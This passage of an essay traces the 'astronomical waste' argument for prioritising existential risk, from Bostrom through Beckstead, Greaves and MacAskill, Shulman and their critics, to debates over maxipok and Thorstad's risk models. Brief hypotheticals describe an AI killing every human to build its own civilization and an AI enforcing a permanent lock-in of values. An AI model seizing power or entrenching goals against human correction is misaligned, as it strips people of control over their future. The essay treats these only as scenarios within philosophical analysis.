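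People who worried about AI were among the first to act on the idea. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and many of its supporters met on LessWrong, the forum he started. By 2010, readers of the charity evaluator GiveWell had asked it several times whether the Institute was worth a donation, according to GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). In its fundraising appeal *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), the Institute said it planned to argue that reducing existential risk was the best use of philanthropic money.

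Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute at length in 2012. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, answered in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, quoting several paragraphs of Bostrom to explain why existential risk matters. The Institute also had to explain why it started with AI, since a vast future is an equally good reason to worry about asteroids. Muehlhauser gave two reasons. He argued that making biotechnology or nanotechnology safe would only protect people until the next danger arose, while a superintelligence with humane goals could prevent every other existential catastrophe for billions of years. He also thought AI would probably be the first such risk people had to face.

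Muehlhauser saw Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute as a natural partner. It could publish peer-reviewed papers and persuade academics, while his own organization could try less conventional methods, such as recruiting mathematicians through a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction.

### A millionth of a percentage point

Many later writers quote Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which estimates in three ways how much future a catastrophe would destroy. His 2003 paper had instead counted the lives lost for each second of delay.

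The first estimate assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. If a billion people can live here at a time, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, there is room for 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. The second counts biological people throughout the reachable universe and comes to at least 10³⁴ years of life, or about 10³² lives. The third assumes that most minds run on computers, and comes to at least 10⁵⁴ years, or 10⁵² lives.

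Bostrom then used only the smallest number, 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, would therefore be worth at least as much as saving 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶, or a hundred million, lives. The calculation treats humanity as safe for the next billion years once it escapes one catastrophe. David Thorstad set out to correct this assumption first in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

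The Earth-only estimate made the argument much harder to dismiss as science fiction, since it doesn't depend on space probes or conscious computers. It also removed the loss from delay, because starlight that nobody would ever use is not wasted, and Earth already has more than a billion people.

Bostrom concluded that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok. He offered it as a rule of thumb for setting priorities and accepted that other things matter morally too. He also no longer wrote mainly for utilitarians, claiming that small reductions in existential risk are enormously valuable under many theories of value.

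### Doing without utilitarianism

Beckstead tried to show exactly how much ethics the argument needs. In his 2013 thesis, he replaced total utilitarianism with four assumptions:

1. A period of history in which people live good lives is better than one in which nothing of value happens.
2. How well history goes overall depends on how well each period goes, and a good period adds the same amount whatever happens in the others.
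3. It makes no difference when a period occurs.
4. The value of a gamble is its expected value.

None of these assumptions specifies what makes a period good, so someone who cares about knowledge or justice could accept them all. Beckstead gave humanity at least a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years and, if it did, at least a 1 percent chance of lasting 100 trillion. Humanity's expected future is then at least 10 billion years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million adds at least 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. A worldwide success that made the present century go twice as well would add the equivalent of one century.

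Beckstead assumed only that future centuries would be about as good as ours, so he didn't need to estimate how many people each star could support. But nearly all of his estimate of 10 billion expected years comes from a 1-in-10,000 chance of an extremely long future. He wrote that he was not very confident in his thesis and thought only that it could well be true. He also considered maxipok too narrow, because smaller lasting changes might matter as much. Philosophers were still debating this in 2026.

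Beckstead's thesis came from inside effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. When Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him about it in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Beckstead was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had recently joined Bostrom's institute.

A year later, Beckstead also dropped the premise that creating extra people has value, which critics often objected to. The Global Priorities Project's *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* starts from Parfit's example of a country that uses up its resources. Conserving them seems about a hundred times as important if a hundred times as many people will live with the results. If the future will contain an overwhelming number of people, improving their lives is overwhelmingly important, even if adding people has no value. This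 version can persuade many people who reject total utilitarianism, but it no longer gives a reason to prevent extinction.

Bostrom kept his own qualification when he brought the argument to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the book's last sentence, he calls reducing existential risk our main moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", and looks forward to "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". The endowment is the same energy and matter that he described as going to waste in 2003, but here he worries that people will lose or misuse it.

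Ord relied much less on large numbers in *The Precipice*. He argued that an existential catastrophe would be terrible for people alive now, destroy humanity's future and betray the generations who built what we inherited. He added that a civilization that risks everything is imprudent, and that we may be the only intelligent life in the universe. A reader can reject total utilitarianism and still accept most of this. Ord's best-known number is his guess of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within a century.

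### What a hundred dollars buys

In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) turned the argument into a comparison of costs. They credit Bostrom with showing what total utilitarianism implies about settling space, and Beckstead with reaching a similar conclusion from somewhat broader assumptions, but claim that their own case needs to assume even less. They use total utilitarianism to calculate their numbers, then argue that the result still holds under several changes to it, including other views of population ethics and extra concern for the worse off. The only controversial assumption they think may be essential concerns very small probabilities.

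Their benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100. They compare this with three ways of reducing existential risk, using three estimates of how many future lives to expect. The largest, 10²⁴, is far below what even a 0.01 percent chance of settling the Milky Way would imply. The smallest, 10¹⁴, is based on ten billion people a century living on Earth for a million years, and is a hundredth of Bostrom's lowest figure.

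| Use of $100 | Lives, if 10²⁴ expected | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate, only the work on AI beats bednets, and its figure has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 percent, and that spending a billion dollars well would prevent it in 1 percent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates. Anyone who uses the smallest estimate to avoid speculating about galaxies therefore has to rely on a guess about AI research.

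The risks from AI also let longtermists rely less on the value of extra lives. A dictator who controlled a superintelligence could impose a bad form of society for as long as civilization lasts. There might then be just as many future people, but their lives would be much worse, which matters even to someone who does not care how many people exist.

### A phrase with two meanings

As the argument spread, "astronomical waste" took on a meaning Bostrom had not intended. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom weighed existential risk against astronomical waste. In a 2014 discussion of existential risk with Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky explained that in his community "x-risk equals astronomical waste, equals anything that stops you from colonizing the galaxy" (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014).

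The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on Bostrom's phrase lists other examples of its use. In 2012 Carl Shulman used it for the loss if an asteroid wiped us out, and in 2019 Siebe Rozendal called extinction an astronomical waste. The entry proposes keeping the phrase for the value lost through delay and using "astronomical stakes", the title of a talk Bostrom gave in 2015, for the value lost by failing to settle space or settling it badly.

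Bostrom's exchange rate between safety and delay shows that the loss from an existential catastrophe is vastly larger than the loss from delay. The two losses can also support opposite policies. "Astronomical waste" originally meant the loss from delay, which is a reason to hurry, so a reader who knows only that 2003 meaning would be puzzled to find the term cited in favor of slowing AI down.

"Astronomical waste" can mean the value lost through delay or through extinction, and an objection to one argument often doesn't apply to the other. If the aestivation hypothesis is right, for example, delaying the settlement of galaxies loses almost nothing, but extinction loses more than it otherwise would. Showing that settlement can wait therefore doesn't answer an author who uses "astronomical waste" to mean extinction.

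### Grants, careers and research

The largest funder influenced by these ideas never fully accepted them. Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. In the 2014 conversation, he called the estimates of future population guesswork. He also doubted that anyone could separate extinction risks from other global disasters, since any collapse might be permanent. Yudkowsky replied that a disaster with a 90 percent chance of ending humanity's prospects is ninety times as important as one with a 1 percent chance.

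Karnofsky (2014), in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, found no obvious flaw in Bostrom's argument but gave it only limited weight, because it depends on speculative predictions about the distant future. He thought that people who aim at tangible good have a better record of improving even the far future than people who follow uncertain theories about it. He still considered reducing catastrophic risks promising, partly because few other philanthropists funded it and partly because philanthropy suits projects with distant benefits.

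By 2021 Karnofsky was arguing in the series *The Most Important Century* that the future would probably be wild rather than boring. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, described the series as part of the worldview behind Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants. Beckstead also worked at Open Philanthropy before running the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker that ended in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

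The foundation's grants for technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and it was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million, then to more than $150 million in the part of 2026 the update covers. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization, for alignment research. Muehlhauser, who had defended the Singularity Institute in 2012, was by then one of the foundation's grantmakers.

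The update attributes this growth to the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within a few years and to expected new donors. It does not mention the number of future lives. The 2003 argument helped create the field that now receives the money, but the documents do not show that it determined the size of the grants.

The argument has influenced career advice more directly. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* draws heavily on Bostrom's 2013 paper to argue that safeguarding the future is the best focus for a career. The organization has since narrowed its own focus, putting its new effort into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence, which it thought companies might plausibly build within a decade (*We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 2025).

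Academic researchers also took up the argument. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, proposed a research field on how institutions should treat the far future, arguing that the case for longtermism is stronger for institutions than for individuals. Hilary Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments support only a minimal version of longtermism. Those arguments do not show that there are many ways to improve the far future, that far-future effects should settle nearly every decision, or that these effects would still come first after society had invested heavily in improving the far future.

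### The same priorities without the numbers

Shulman, who had used the term "astronomical waste" for extinction, later argued that governments can mostly ignore the astronomical waste argument. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), he and Elliott Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a government pays for safety whenever the benefits to its own citizens exceed the cost. They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous AI. They expect these measures to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

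With 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 330,000 lives at about $1.2 million each. American agencies routinely approve safety rules that cost several times as much per life, because they value a life saved at around $10 million. On these figures, the government should spend far more than it does even if it gives no weight to future generations.

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments for catastrophe policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and little more. A government that followed strong longtermism could impose heavy sacrifices on its citizens, who would not accept them. Ordinary analysis would rule out a few worthwhile projects, such as shelters that protect too few people to justify their cost but might let humanity recover from a catastrophe. Citizens might still agree to pay a modest amount for these out of concern for their descendants.

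The 0.1-percentage-point figure is a judgment, like the AI figures that Greaves and MacAskill use. The argument also works better for a rich government than for a charity. If the same spending protected all eight billion people, each life would cost about $50,000 to save, more than ten times as much as with bednets. A donor who wants to help people now alive would need much cheaper ways to reduce the risk. Without them, the case for putting existential risk ahead of malaria still depends on the large number of possible future people.

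80,000 Hours combines the two approaches. It first multiplies a 3 percent chance of extinction this century by a population of ten billion, which gives 300 million expected deaths. It then adds future generations, which it says make the stakes millions of times higher.

### Does present suffering become negligible?

The philosopher Alice Crary and Émile Torres, a former longtermist, object to this kind of multiplication. In a 2021 essay for *Aeon*, Torres argued that counting trillions of possible lives makes any disaster that leaves survivors look trivial. Torres cited Bostrom's remark in 2002 that the world wars and other past catastrophes were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Bostrom was describing their effect on humanity's long-term fate, and had called such events tragic for the people affected. In *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023), Crary argued that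 the movement draws attention away from people who suffer now and from the economic and political arrangements that harm them.

The arithmetic supports Torres. A million lives is one ten-billionth of Bostrom's smallest estimate. If expected lives were all that mattered, a policy that killed a million people would be justified whenever it lowered the risk of extinction by more than a hundred-millionth of a percentage point.

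Torres also quotes Beckstead's thesis, where he wrote that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers. He was comparing later effects on the world and did not claim that anyone's life is worth less in itself. Saving a life also usually costs far less in a poor country, so other things are rarely equal. But if effects on the far future matter most, a large enough difference in them would outweigh the difference in cost, so the critics are right that his reasoning could favor the rich.

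Greaves and MacAskill reply to part of this criticism. They claim only that the far-future benefits are many times larger than the good people can do in the near future, not that the near-future good is small in absolute terms. They also compare only options that do no net harm in the near future, which excludes the policy that kills a million people. This answers the charge that they would approve of atrocities, but not the worry about neglect. When money is limited, a cause that always comes second may get nothing, however important it is in absolute terms.

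The philosopher Peter Singer (2021) suggested, as a compromise, preferring ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people now and in the near future. Pandemic preparation fits this well, but research on superintelligence fits only if the danger is close, as Coefficient Giving now thinks it may be.

The main funder, Coefficient Giving, still funds work that helps the poor. AI safety grants made up at most about a third of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025. GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. According to EA Funds, Coefficient Giving later raised this to $1 billion, describing the increase as a one-off surge. That would make its giving to GiveWell's recommendations roughly equal to its AI safety grants for the year. But this is weak evidence that the argument allows for helping present people, since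 Karnofsky had given the argument only limited weight from the start.

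## Is preventing catastrophe the best way to improve the far future?

Many people persuaded by Bostrom's argument set out to prevent particular catastrophes. In a 2013 post, Beckstead objected that Bostrom had shown only that the chance of settling space matters far more than the date. People might also change what the settled future is like, for example by influencing the values or laws it inherits, and Bostrom's comparison does not show that this would do less good than preventing a catastrophe.

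Beckstead set out the argument in six steps:

1. The expected scale of humanity's future influence is astronomical.
2. If so, the future has astronomical expected value.
3. If the future is worth that much, what matters most is to maximize humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some things we can do would lower existential risk by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
5. If humanity's potential matters most and we can lower the risk by that much, the best thing to do depends mainly on how our options affect existential risk.
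6. Therefore, the best thing to do depends mainly on how our options affect existential risk.

He doubted step five. Extinction would be far worse than a flawed social norm that made the whole future a millionth worse, but the size of a problem is only weak evidence about where effort does the most good. That also depends on how many people already work on the problem and how much further work would achieve.

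Beckstead used the term "trajectory change" for a lasting change to how the future unfolds. He counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme example, but the term is more useful for other lasting changes. Edison mostly sped things up, since somebody else would soon have invented the light bulb. The US Constitution is a better example of a trajectory change, because it could easily have been different and has been hard to alter ever since. Some readers replied that our descendants will be far wiser than we are and can repair anything short of extinction. Beckstead agreed that they would repair most flaws, but he thought some might be too well protected. For example, people might divide the resources of space according to wealth, leaving less for those who would use them well, or a constitution might favor one class of people and require a large supermajority to amend it.

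Beckstead therefore rewrote the last three steps to refer to changing humanity's trajectory instead of reducing existential risk. The new conclusion is more likely to be true, but it gives less guidance. In an emailed reply that Beckstead published with the post, Bostrom joked that anyone who keeps weakening a principle will arrive at "maximize expected good" and can rest there, "having achieved perfect sterility".

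Bostrom also answered, more seriously, that existential risk already includes getting permanently stuck in a radically worse condition, so it covers many trajectory changes. He thought the concept was most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. They might, because extinction is all or nothing and many civilizations that start out good enough might approach the best possible course over time. He accepted that if futures instead vary continuously in value, we would need a more complicated calculation. Beckstead agreed that whether futures divide this way was a key question, but replied that step five needs high confidence that they do.

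### Safety at a price

MacAskill and Assadi develop Beckstead's objection in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They compare each action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money they control. Let C stand for existential catastrophe and V for the value of the future. P_x is the probability of avoiding C if someone does x, and K_x is the expected value of V if someone does x and avoids C. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. If a future after catastrophe is worth nothing, the increase in expected value from doing x is

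ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The term (P_x − P_b)K_b is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The term P_x(K_x − K_b) is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if we avoid it.

An action can have a positive existential impact and a negative trajectory impact. Suppose small terrorist groups will soon have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making civilization 5 percent less valuable at all later times. If K_b is 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95, yet maxipok, Bostrom's rule to maximize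 the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, recommends the government. The government would raise expected value only if the initial risk were above 5 percent, but maxipok recommends it in either case because the rule ignores the trajectory impact.

MacAskill and Assadi allow maxipok to fall slightly short of the best action. On their version, in the decisions that matter most for the far future, an action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90 percent of the greatest possible gain might have to achieve 88 percent of the greatest possible reduction in existential risk.

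Preventing catastrophe would be the best way to improve the far future if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we did could produce a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. They add that differences within each group must be tiny compared with the gap between the two groups. We could then make an important difference only by changing the chance of ending up in the high-value group.

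### Would a good enough civilization become the best?

One defense of Dichotomy is Bostrom's suggestion that good civilizations keep getting better. Perhaps any society good enough to achieve 1 percent of what is possible will eventually achieve 90 percent, much as a planet's gravity captures an object that comes close enough. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who controlled the world might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them.

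Most people are not like this dictator, and there is an economic argument that they would converge if they became rich enough. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral causes. Each extra unit spent on themselves adds less than the one before, while each unit spent on moral causes adds about the same. Take f(x) = 100 ln x and g(y) = 0.001y. This person cares very little about morality and spends their first 100,000 units on themselves, but everything beyond that goes to moral causes. With a trillion units to spend, they would keep only one ten-millionth for themselves.

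But selfish desires don't always level off. Someone might want to live as long as possible, or to own as many galaxies as they can. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. And people who do spend their fortunes on moral causes may be wrong about morality and fill space with temples to their god.

One reader of the paper argued that people who want to do whatever is right, even if it differs from what they now believe, might converge if they shared all their evidence. The reader pointed out that this would not work if one person simply wants to help chickens and another simply wants to help cows. Convergence therefore depends on what kind of moral motives powerful people will have, which the wealth argument does not address.

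In his 2013 reply to Beckstead, Yudkowsky gave a different reason for expecting a two-peaked future. He expected everything to depend on whether people built a self-improving AI with good values before something permanently prevented it, which he called a pass-fail test. Beckstead thought a future with many centers of power was also plausible, and that smaller trajectory changes could matter a great deal in such a future.

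### Is there a limit to how good things can get?

Dichotomy might also hold if great futures are easy to reach. Suppose the value of an outcome is f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ), where vᵢ is the wellbeing of person i and f rises with total wellbeing but never passes some upper limit. If the limit is low enough, most futures in which humanity survives will come close to it.

This matches some common intuitions. In one possible future, a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, living without war on an Earth that has recovered its wilderness. MacAskill and Assadi would not exchange this future for a 0.1 percent chance of a better one, however good, and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. A total utilitarian who expects the better future to be a settled supercluster would accept the exchange, because that future could contain trillions of times as many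 people.

However, the limit has to fall within a fairly narrow range. Surviving futures will differ greatly in value if it is too high, and there is little left to gain from survival if it is so low that the world is already near it. A limit also makes the value of our actions depend on distant facts that seem irrelevant, such as how well ancient societies lived or whether there are happy aliens. If the universe already contains an enormous population, anything humans do changes the total so little that the curve is almost straight over that range, and someone who accepts the limit will act much as if there were none.

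The limit also seems wrong for suffering. In one example, all the resources of the solar system will support beings in agony. A gamble offers some chance of ending civilization painlessly before this begins, but otherwise makes the population in agony ten times as large. If ten times as much agony is ten times as bad, we should take the gamble only if the chance of the larger population in agony is below 10 percent. (MacAskill and Assadi reverse this, saying the chance of the painless ending must be below 10 percent.) MacAskill and Assadi find it fairly plausible that badness does grow in proportion to the amount of agony, which would mean there is no limit to how bad the future could be.

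If the value of a good future has an upper limit but the badness of a bad one does not, making bad futures less bad could matter as much as anything else. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If one good solar system achieves nearly all the possible value, while suffering adds up across all the systems, then even a tiny chance of the worst future outweighs any good one. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this view could imply that extinction is preferable, so it is a poor defense of maxipok.

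### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The best use of matter and energy, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", may be thousands of times better than any ordinary use. For someone who values only pleasure, valorium would be hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. If the difference is that large, a civilization that filled space with ordinary happy lives would achieve less than a thousandth of the value it could have, and only civilizations that made valorium would count as great.

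The fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless does not help this defense, because people can deliberately make rare arrangements, such as cars. The comparison has to be with what future people are likely to do, and the evidence about that is thin. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss before his epileptic seizures might be worth ten years of life. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. These reports suggest that the best experiences could be enormously better than ordinary ones. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave the same way.

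Another test is to ask whether you would trade ten years as good as the best moments of your life for three days of the best experience possible, with the rest of the ten years neutral. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so someone who refuses seems to doubt that the best possible experience is a thousand times better. But nobody has had that experience. There was no evolutionary pressure to make our joys as intense as possible, and future minds could have a very different range. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, which seems right.

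*Beyond Maxipok*, an earlier post by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, makes a more promising case for two peaks. He thinks a civilization must get many decisions right to come anywhere near the best future, and almost certainly won't do so by luck. It would therefore need a process that makes good decisions systematically, and a process that reliable would probably get nearly all of them right. Futures in between would be rare because they require a civilization to be good at some of these decisions and bad at others. This explains why surviving futures could be either great or nearly worthless, but the argument is strongest if a single process decides how people use everything.

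### What if people share out the galaxies?

Groups with different values may settle different parts of space. If one group uses 30 percent of the resources as well as possible and the others waste theirs, the future achieves 30 percent of its potential, and a different division of space could produce any other percentage. MacAskill and Assadi therefore think Dichotomy fails even if valorium exists or most societies converge on the best values. Giving a group with better values a slightly larger share would improve the future slightly, but the change would be too small to count as preventing an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt had also allowed for a divided future, but he expected trade between the groups to make intermediate outcomes less likely.

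Another reader thought division might support Dichotomy. If thousands of groups settled space independently, the good and bad ones would average out, and most surviving futures would have about the same total value. That is true, but people might still be able to change the average. If each group had a 30 percent chance of using its share well, raising that chance to 31 percent would make the whole future about 3 percent better. Averaging therefore supports maxipok only if nobody can shift the chance for all the groups at once, which someone might do by changing the values they start with.

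Uncertainty weakens Dichotomy further. Suppose you are 80 percent confident that futures have two peaks, so that the world government's flaws would disappear in the long run, and you think there is a 20 percent chance that the government would make the future 5 percent worse. The expected loss is then 1 percent of the future's value, the same as the gain from removing the risk of extinction. Maxipok would be right in this case only if you were more than 80 percent confident in the two-peaked picture.

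This calculation assumes that the future is equally valuable on both pictures. If the best futures were far better on the two-peaked picture, that picture could dominate the calculation even if we had little confidence in it. But philosophers disagree about how to compare value across moral theories. One method treats some familiar harm, such as stubbing a toe, as equally bad on every theory. A theory on which valorium is a thousand times better than ordinary uses then gets far more influence than one on which it is ten times better. But a theory on which it is ten billion times better gets even more, and the expected value may have no limit. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a reason to distrust the method.

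### Does anything except extinction last?

Maxipok could be right simply because extinction is permanent, while most of what people do now may make no difference in a million years. In *Beyond Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt describes the future as covered in fog, because people can usually plan less than twenty years ahead and can rarely predict the effects of their actions beyond a thousand years. Extinction is an exception because we know what the world would be like afterwards. A sensible aim would then be to make sure that things still look all right at the furthest point we can foresee, and leave the rest to the people alive then.

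MacAskill and Assadi answer that this reasoning supports a narrower rule of keeping some civilization descended from ours in existence. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilization would satisfy that rule. Anyone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the far future must believe that the AI's values would last. But if those values can last, an AI could presumably also preserve values or institutions that people chose, including ones that are only somewhat bad.

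Lock-in is their term for civilization entering a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, and describe two ways it could happen. First, people could have an advanced AI enforce a constitution. Unlike human officials, who die and change their minds, an AI could keep copies of itself in many places and check them against the original to make sure its goals had not changed. Second, people could settle space, where the distances between stars may make a settled system so easy to defend that whoever arrives first can keep it indefinitely.

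Events well before either of these could also have permanent effects. A dictator who seized power for ten years might use that time to find ways to stay in power for another twenty, and get advanced AI in that period.

A reader raised two doubts about lock-in by AI. The AI would keep learning about the world, and what it learned might change how it understood its own goals. It might also sometimes act at random, which could eventually let civilization escape. Neither seems likely to undo a lock-in quickly, but even a late escape could prevent most of the harm. In the Forethought example, the world government makes each year 5 percent worse. If civilization could last a billion years, that government would have to last about 200 million years before its harm outweighed the benefit of removing a 1 percent risk of extinction. If it fell after a million years, the loss would be only 0.005 percent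 of the future.

The best remaining argument for giving priority to preventing extinction is that nobody has to maintain extinction for 200 million years, whereas every other lasting change needs something to keep protecting it. The moral philosopher Fin Moorhouse, who has written with MacAskill on the subject, said in a *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he is not confident our actions will still have effects in millions of years, but he finds it plausible enough to affect what people should work on.

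### How much could improvement add?

MacAskill and Trammell argue in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) that there is far more room to improve the futures in which we survive than to make survival more likely. They estimate the value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value, and F is the expected value of the future if we do, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. They suggest 80 percent for S and 10 percent for F. Raising F by one percentage point then adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, while raising S by one point adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, an eighth as much. F is also 90 points short of its maximum and S only 20, so closing 1 percent of the gap in F does 36 times as much good as closing 1 percent of the gap in S.

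They also suspect that worlds at greater risk of catastrophe would have worse futures if they survived. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. If we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, our world is very probably the badly run one. The future we saved is then worth 1.9 percent of the best on average, rather than the 10 percent we would have expected without that information.

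F depends on how good the best future is. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* acknowledges that if ordinary happy societies come close to the best, F is high and there is more to gain from survival. Even if F is low, the future need not be bleak. Moorhouse stressed in the same *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be wildly better than the world today.

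MacAskill and Trammell think improving F is 10 to 100 times as neglected as improving S, but 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Combined with their view that improving F is about 100 times larger in scale, these guesses would make work on F 10 to 1,000 times better than work on S. They conclude only that work on F is at least comparable in value, and say that if their case fails, it is probably because no one can make progress on F.

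Many people on the Effective Altruism Forum had the same worry during its *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025. Members voted on whether an extra person or dollar would do more good by making extinction less likely or by improving the futures in which we survive. In the *Discussion Thread*, several who preferred preventing extinction said they did not know how to improve the far future. One added that people a century ago would have liked futures that look bad today, so it seemed safer to make sure there is a future than to decide what it should be like. Others thought that few people work on improving the future and that decisions in the next few decades could settle its course.

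The question defined extinction as the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI. MacAskill pointed out that most work on AI safety would then count as improving the future rather than preventing extinction, because an AI that killed every human would survive. Another participant in the *Existential Choices Debate Week* complained that few projects clearly do only one of these. The votes are therefore hard to read as for or against maxipok, which also treats a worthless future run by AI as a catastrophe.

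### Is maxipok only a rule of thumb?

Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that MacAskill and Assadi treat maxipok as a claim that could be false. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with the alternatives, so one example of bad advice does not refute it. Cotton-Barratt also prefers a weaker version of Dichotomy, on which most predictable lock-ins that take us away from the best futures would lose more than 90 percent of those futures' value. These lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean avoiding them.

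This is a fair defense of what Bostrom wrote, although he presented maxipok as a strong guide to action for people with utilitarian concerns. The defense is less helpful to people who used maxipok to rule out other kinds of work. The loss from the world government is only 5 percent, so even the weaker version holds only if such cases are rare, and Cotton-Barratt relies mainly on intuition to support that claim.

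A rule can also be useful because people can agree on it. One reader noted that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last. Trying to improve the future directly could therefore start conflicts that preventing catastrophe would not.

MacAskill and Assadi avoid some of this conflict by recommending ways to keep decisions open. For example, treaties on space or on the rights of digital minds could expire unless governments renewed them, and a temporary ban could stop anyone from claiming other star systems too early. They also want to prevent any one country or company from controlling advanced AI, and to encourage moral debate before anything becomes permanent. In *Beyond Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt similarly wants the world to end up with institutions that can reflect well and correct their own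 mistakes, but thinks we understand too little about them to commit to a design now. Bostrom made a similar suggestion to Beckstead in 2013, that people with different moral views might all support creating a civilization that could be trusted to resolve moral uncertainty well.

These proposals leave Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed intact, but they imply that "Minimize existential risk!" leaves out some of what a total utilitarian should care about. The goal is to maximize the chance of survival multiplied by the value of surviving, so a safety measure that makes the future permanently worse may not be worth taking. Counting the value of surviving also further weakens the case for speed. If the future lasts a billion years, permanently improving it by one part in a million is worth a delay of a thousand years, even if the delay doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe.

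## Is lowering this century's risk worth an astronomical amount?

Bostrom estimates that a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth a hundred million lives, treating humanity as safe once it has escaped a single catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad asks what the reduction is worth if the danger returns every century. He accepts total utilitarianism and expected value for the sake of argument, because he wants to persuade people who already agree with Bostrom about ethics. He also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction to keep the mathematics simple.

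### A danger that never goes away

The first model in *High risk, low reward*, which Thorstad takes from Ord, has only two numbers. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same chance r of extinction. Humanity survives the next i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i, so its whole future is worth

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

This comes to 999 centuries like ours if the risk is 0.1 percent a century, but only four if it is 20 percent, which is a little above Ord's guess for this century.

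Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gets this century's v plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The cut is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv.

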